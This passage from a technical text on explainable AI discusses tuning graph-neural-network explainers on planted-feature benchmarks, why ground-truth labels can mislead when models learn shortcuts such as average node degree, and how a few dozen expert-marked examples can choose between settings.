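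Let κ be the correlation, across configurations, between explanation AUC on the planted data and on the real data. The formula for the gain from tuning on a prediction score applies with κ in place of ρ. With 12 configurations and a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gain is 9.8 points if κ = 0.6, compared with 4.9 points for a prediction score with ρ = 0.3. A planted set is therefore worth building even if its ranking is only roughly right, as long as it ranks the configurations better than validation accuracy does.

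Settings chosen on planted features fail most clearly when the real features are a different size. An occlusion square that suits a small planted watermark will be too small for a large tumour. Agarwal and colleagues found explanations about 60% less unfaithful when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was a house, so even a modest change in size can matter. Since the true size is unknown, it is safer to plant features of several sizes and keep a setting that does reasonably well on all of them.

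The evidence on transfer is mostly indirect. Miao and colleagues tuned GSAT on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5 and reused the settings at 0.7 and 0.9. From b = 0.5 to 0.9, explanation AUC rose by about 5 points with the PNA network and fell by about 6 with GIN. The settings still worked, but nobody tuned again at the higher values, so we don't know how much better other settings would have done. It was also an easy test, since the motifs, the bases and the network stayed the same.

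DIR's published setting failed for them. It came from the same data but a different network, which is a good reason to use the same network on the planted data as on the real data. Even after they searched for a new value, DIR's explanation AUC was 29 points lower at b = 0.9 than at b = 0.5. Either the settings chosen at 0.5 did not suit 0.9, or no setting would have worked at 0.9.

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers tuned explainers on a network trained on graphs with randomly paired motifs and bases, then applied them with the same settings to a second network, trained on graphs where certain motifs usually came with certain bases. The second network was 99.4% accurate when the pairing held but only 76.5% when it was random, so it relied partly on the bases. A good explainer should rank the motif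 lower for this network than for the first.

PGExplainer's explanation AUC for the motif did not fall, going from 0.711 on the first network to 0.748 on the second. A modified version also keeps the network's internal representation of the selected part close to that of the whole graph, and its AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.266. The researchers count this as a success, and the change is in the right direction. But an AUC of 0.266 means that the explainer usually ranked the base above the motif, and the second network must still use the motif a good deal, because it classifies 76.5% of randomly paired graphs correctly with three classes to choose from. The settings may therefore have transferred less well than it seems. Tuning again on the second network would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not do so.

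Rankings of whole explainers often fail to transfer. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara and colleagues (2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient methods did better on tasks with complex graphs. PageRank scores nodes by their position in the graph without using the model, so its success also suggests that the synthetic tasks were too easy. SubgraphX was the best explainer on average on ShapeGGen's artificial graphs, but it was poor at finding muon hits in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. In the bird photographs that Zhou and colleagues altered, SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration, such as a watermark or blurring.

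Differences between explainers are usually larger than differences between settings of one explainer, so these failures are a bad sign for choosing between settings. Similarly, for sparse autoencoders, broad rankings carried over from artificial data to language models, but small improvements did not. None of these experiments included a direct test for feature attributions, which would run the same grid of settings on a planted dataset and on a real one with expert labels, and report κ.

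### When the planted label is not the model's reason

A model may also solve the planted task in a way that its designers did not expect. The "true" explanation is then wrong for that model, and tuning on it favours settings that hide what the model does. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this objection to the standard graph benchmarks. They described five pitfalls:

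- The model predicts one class by default, using a constant (bias) term and no evidence from the input.
- The input contains more evidence than the model needs.
- A trivial method can find the explanation.
- The model is too weak to have learned the intended rule.
- The model's architecture leads it to a different rule.

*DT+GNN* (2022) shows the first two in a network made of decision trees, whose rules people can read. The network was 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs, but it had learned to detect only houses. It predicted "house" if at least five nodes looked like part of a house, and "ring" otherwise. The official explanation for a ring graph is the ring, which this model never detects. On another benchmark, where rings hang from a tree, the model recognised a ring node by neighbours that have exactly two connections. It needed only part of the ring, although the official explanation includes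 all of it.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found another way to get a perfect score on BA-2Motifs, using the average number of connections per node. This average is 2.08 in every house graph and 2 in every ring graph, because a house has one more edge than a five-node ring. They trained three networks, all 100% accurate, and compared the output of Integrated Gradients with two possible explanations, the official motif and the set of nodes with more than three connections, which raise the average.

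| Network | Explanation AUC, official motif | Explanation AUC, highly connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GC | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The official explanation appears to be right for GIN and wrong for GESN. Someone who tuned an explainer for GESN on the official labels would reject the settings that best describe the network. This evidence is partly circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer what each network does from the explainers they are testing. However, a second explainer, CAM, also scored 1.00 for GESN on the highly connected nodes, which would be unlikely if GESN did not use them.

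Careful design can answer most of this objection. Most importantly, only the planted feature should predict the label, which random relabelling at r = 0.5 ensures. Otherwise, the supposed true explanation may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds and treated the background as the true explanation. A model trained on those pictures could predict well from the animal alone, the background alone or both.

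The model must also be more accurate than it could be without using the labelled features. For molecules, that limit is 83. If the model can use the absence of a feature, the explanation labels should cover every place where the feature could have been, or the user should score explanations only for the class that contains it, as Miao and colleagues did for LRI.

If an input contains several sufficient explanations, an explainer should get full credit for finding one. Agarwal and colleagues compare the explanation with each valid answer and keep the best match. They measure the match with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, suppose a molecule has two separate groups of three atoms, and either group is enough to determine the label. An explainer that marks one whole group plus one irrelevant atom scores 3/4, whereas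 a comparison with all six atoms would give 3/7.

A simple baseline can show that a task is too easy. According to *Distill n' Explain* (2023), a simple baseline that exploits regularities in the popular graph benchmarks would have ranked first among the explainers tested on one type of network. The replacements that Faber and colleagues proposed can also be too easy. On two of them, a method that explains a simple substitute for the network instead of the network itself was 94.0% and 99.5% accurate.

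Deleting the supposedly important edges and retraining the model also helps to check the labels, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) applies this check to official explanations. If accuracy falls no further than after deleting random edges, the labels are not useful for tuning. However, the check can miss a wrong label. Deleting the house or ring from a BA-2Motifs graph also removes the difference in average connections, so a retrained model would do badly whether the original model had relied on the shape or on that difference.

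These conditions make the planted task less realistic. At r = 0.5 the model depends on one feature, while a real model usually combines many. At a higher r the original features become useful again, but the true explanation is less certain. Zhou and colleagues showed that, for a perfectly accurate model, the planted feature should receive at least 1.5 − r of the total Shapley importance, which averages a feature's contribution to accuracy with and without the other features. At r = 0.8, its correct share could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A user can reject a setting that gives the planted feature 20%, but cannot choose between settings that give it 75% and 95%.

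### What a few dozen expert labels can do

Users can avoid the problem of transfer by asking an expert to mark the important features in a small number of real examples. Suppose a setting's explanation AUC, multiplied by 100, has a standard deviation of 20 points between examples. Suppose also that the scores of any two settings on the same examples have a correlation of 0.8, because some examples are hard whatever the setting. The difference between two settings then has a standard deviation of

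20 · √(2 · (1 − 0.8)) = 12.6 points

per example, and a standard error of 12.6/√n over n examples. The last two columns of the table show how closely the measured scores follow the true quality of the settings, depending on how much the settings really differ.

| Marked examples | Standard error of a difference | Correlation with true quality, settings differ by 10 points (SD) | Correlation with true quality, settings differ by 2 points (SD) |
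|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With 30 examples, a difference has to be about 4.6 points to reach two standard errors. Thirty examples would therefore be enough to distinguish the two versions of LRI on the two-muon data with EGNN, where they differed by 15.8 points, but not on the three-muon data, where they differed by 1.3.

Choosing a good setting takes fewer examples than proving it is the best. Even ten examples give a correlation of 0.58 when the settings are close, well above the 0.3 used earlier to illustrate a prediction score. So the 100 to 200 annotated reviews that Chang and colleagues considered too few to split would have been plenty for choosing settings.

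These figures assume that the marked examples are typical and the marks are correct. When Tětková and colleagues had barley kernels marked, they kept only images where the answer seemed obvious, so a setting tuned on those images might do worse on unclear cases. Experts also mark what they believe determines the label, which may not be what the model relies on. More examples of the same kind would not correct either problem.

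The examples used for tuning must stay out of the test set. If 12 settings are equally good and the user compares them on 30 examples, the top scorer will look about 2.7 points better than it is, on average. If the user first cuts the 12 candidates to three with planted data, the expected exaggeration falls to about 1.4 points, and the expert labels are needed only to choose among those three.

Using expert labels also changes what researchers can claim. A method tuned only on planted data is still label-free in the sense that it needs no explanation labels from the real data. If researchers use 30 expert-marked examples to choose the settings, it becomes a few-label method. They should report the number of examples and let every competing method use the same 30.
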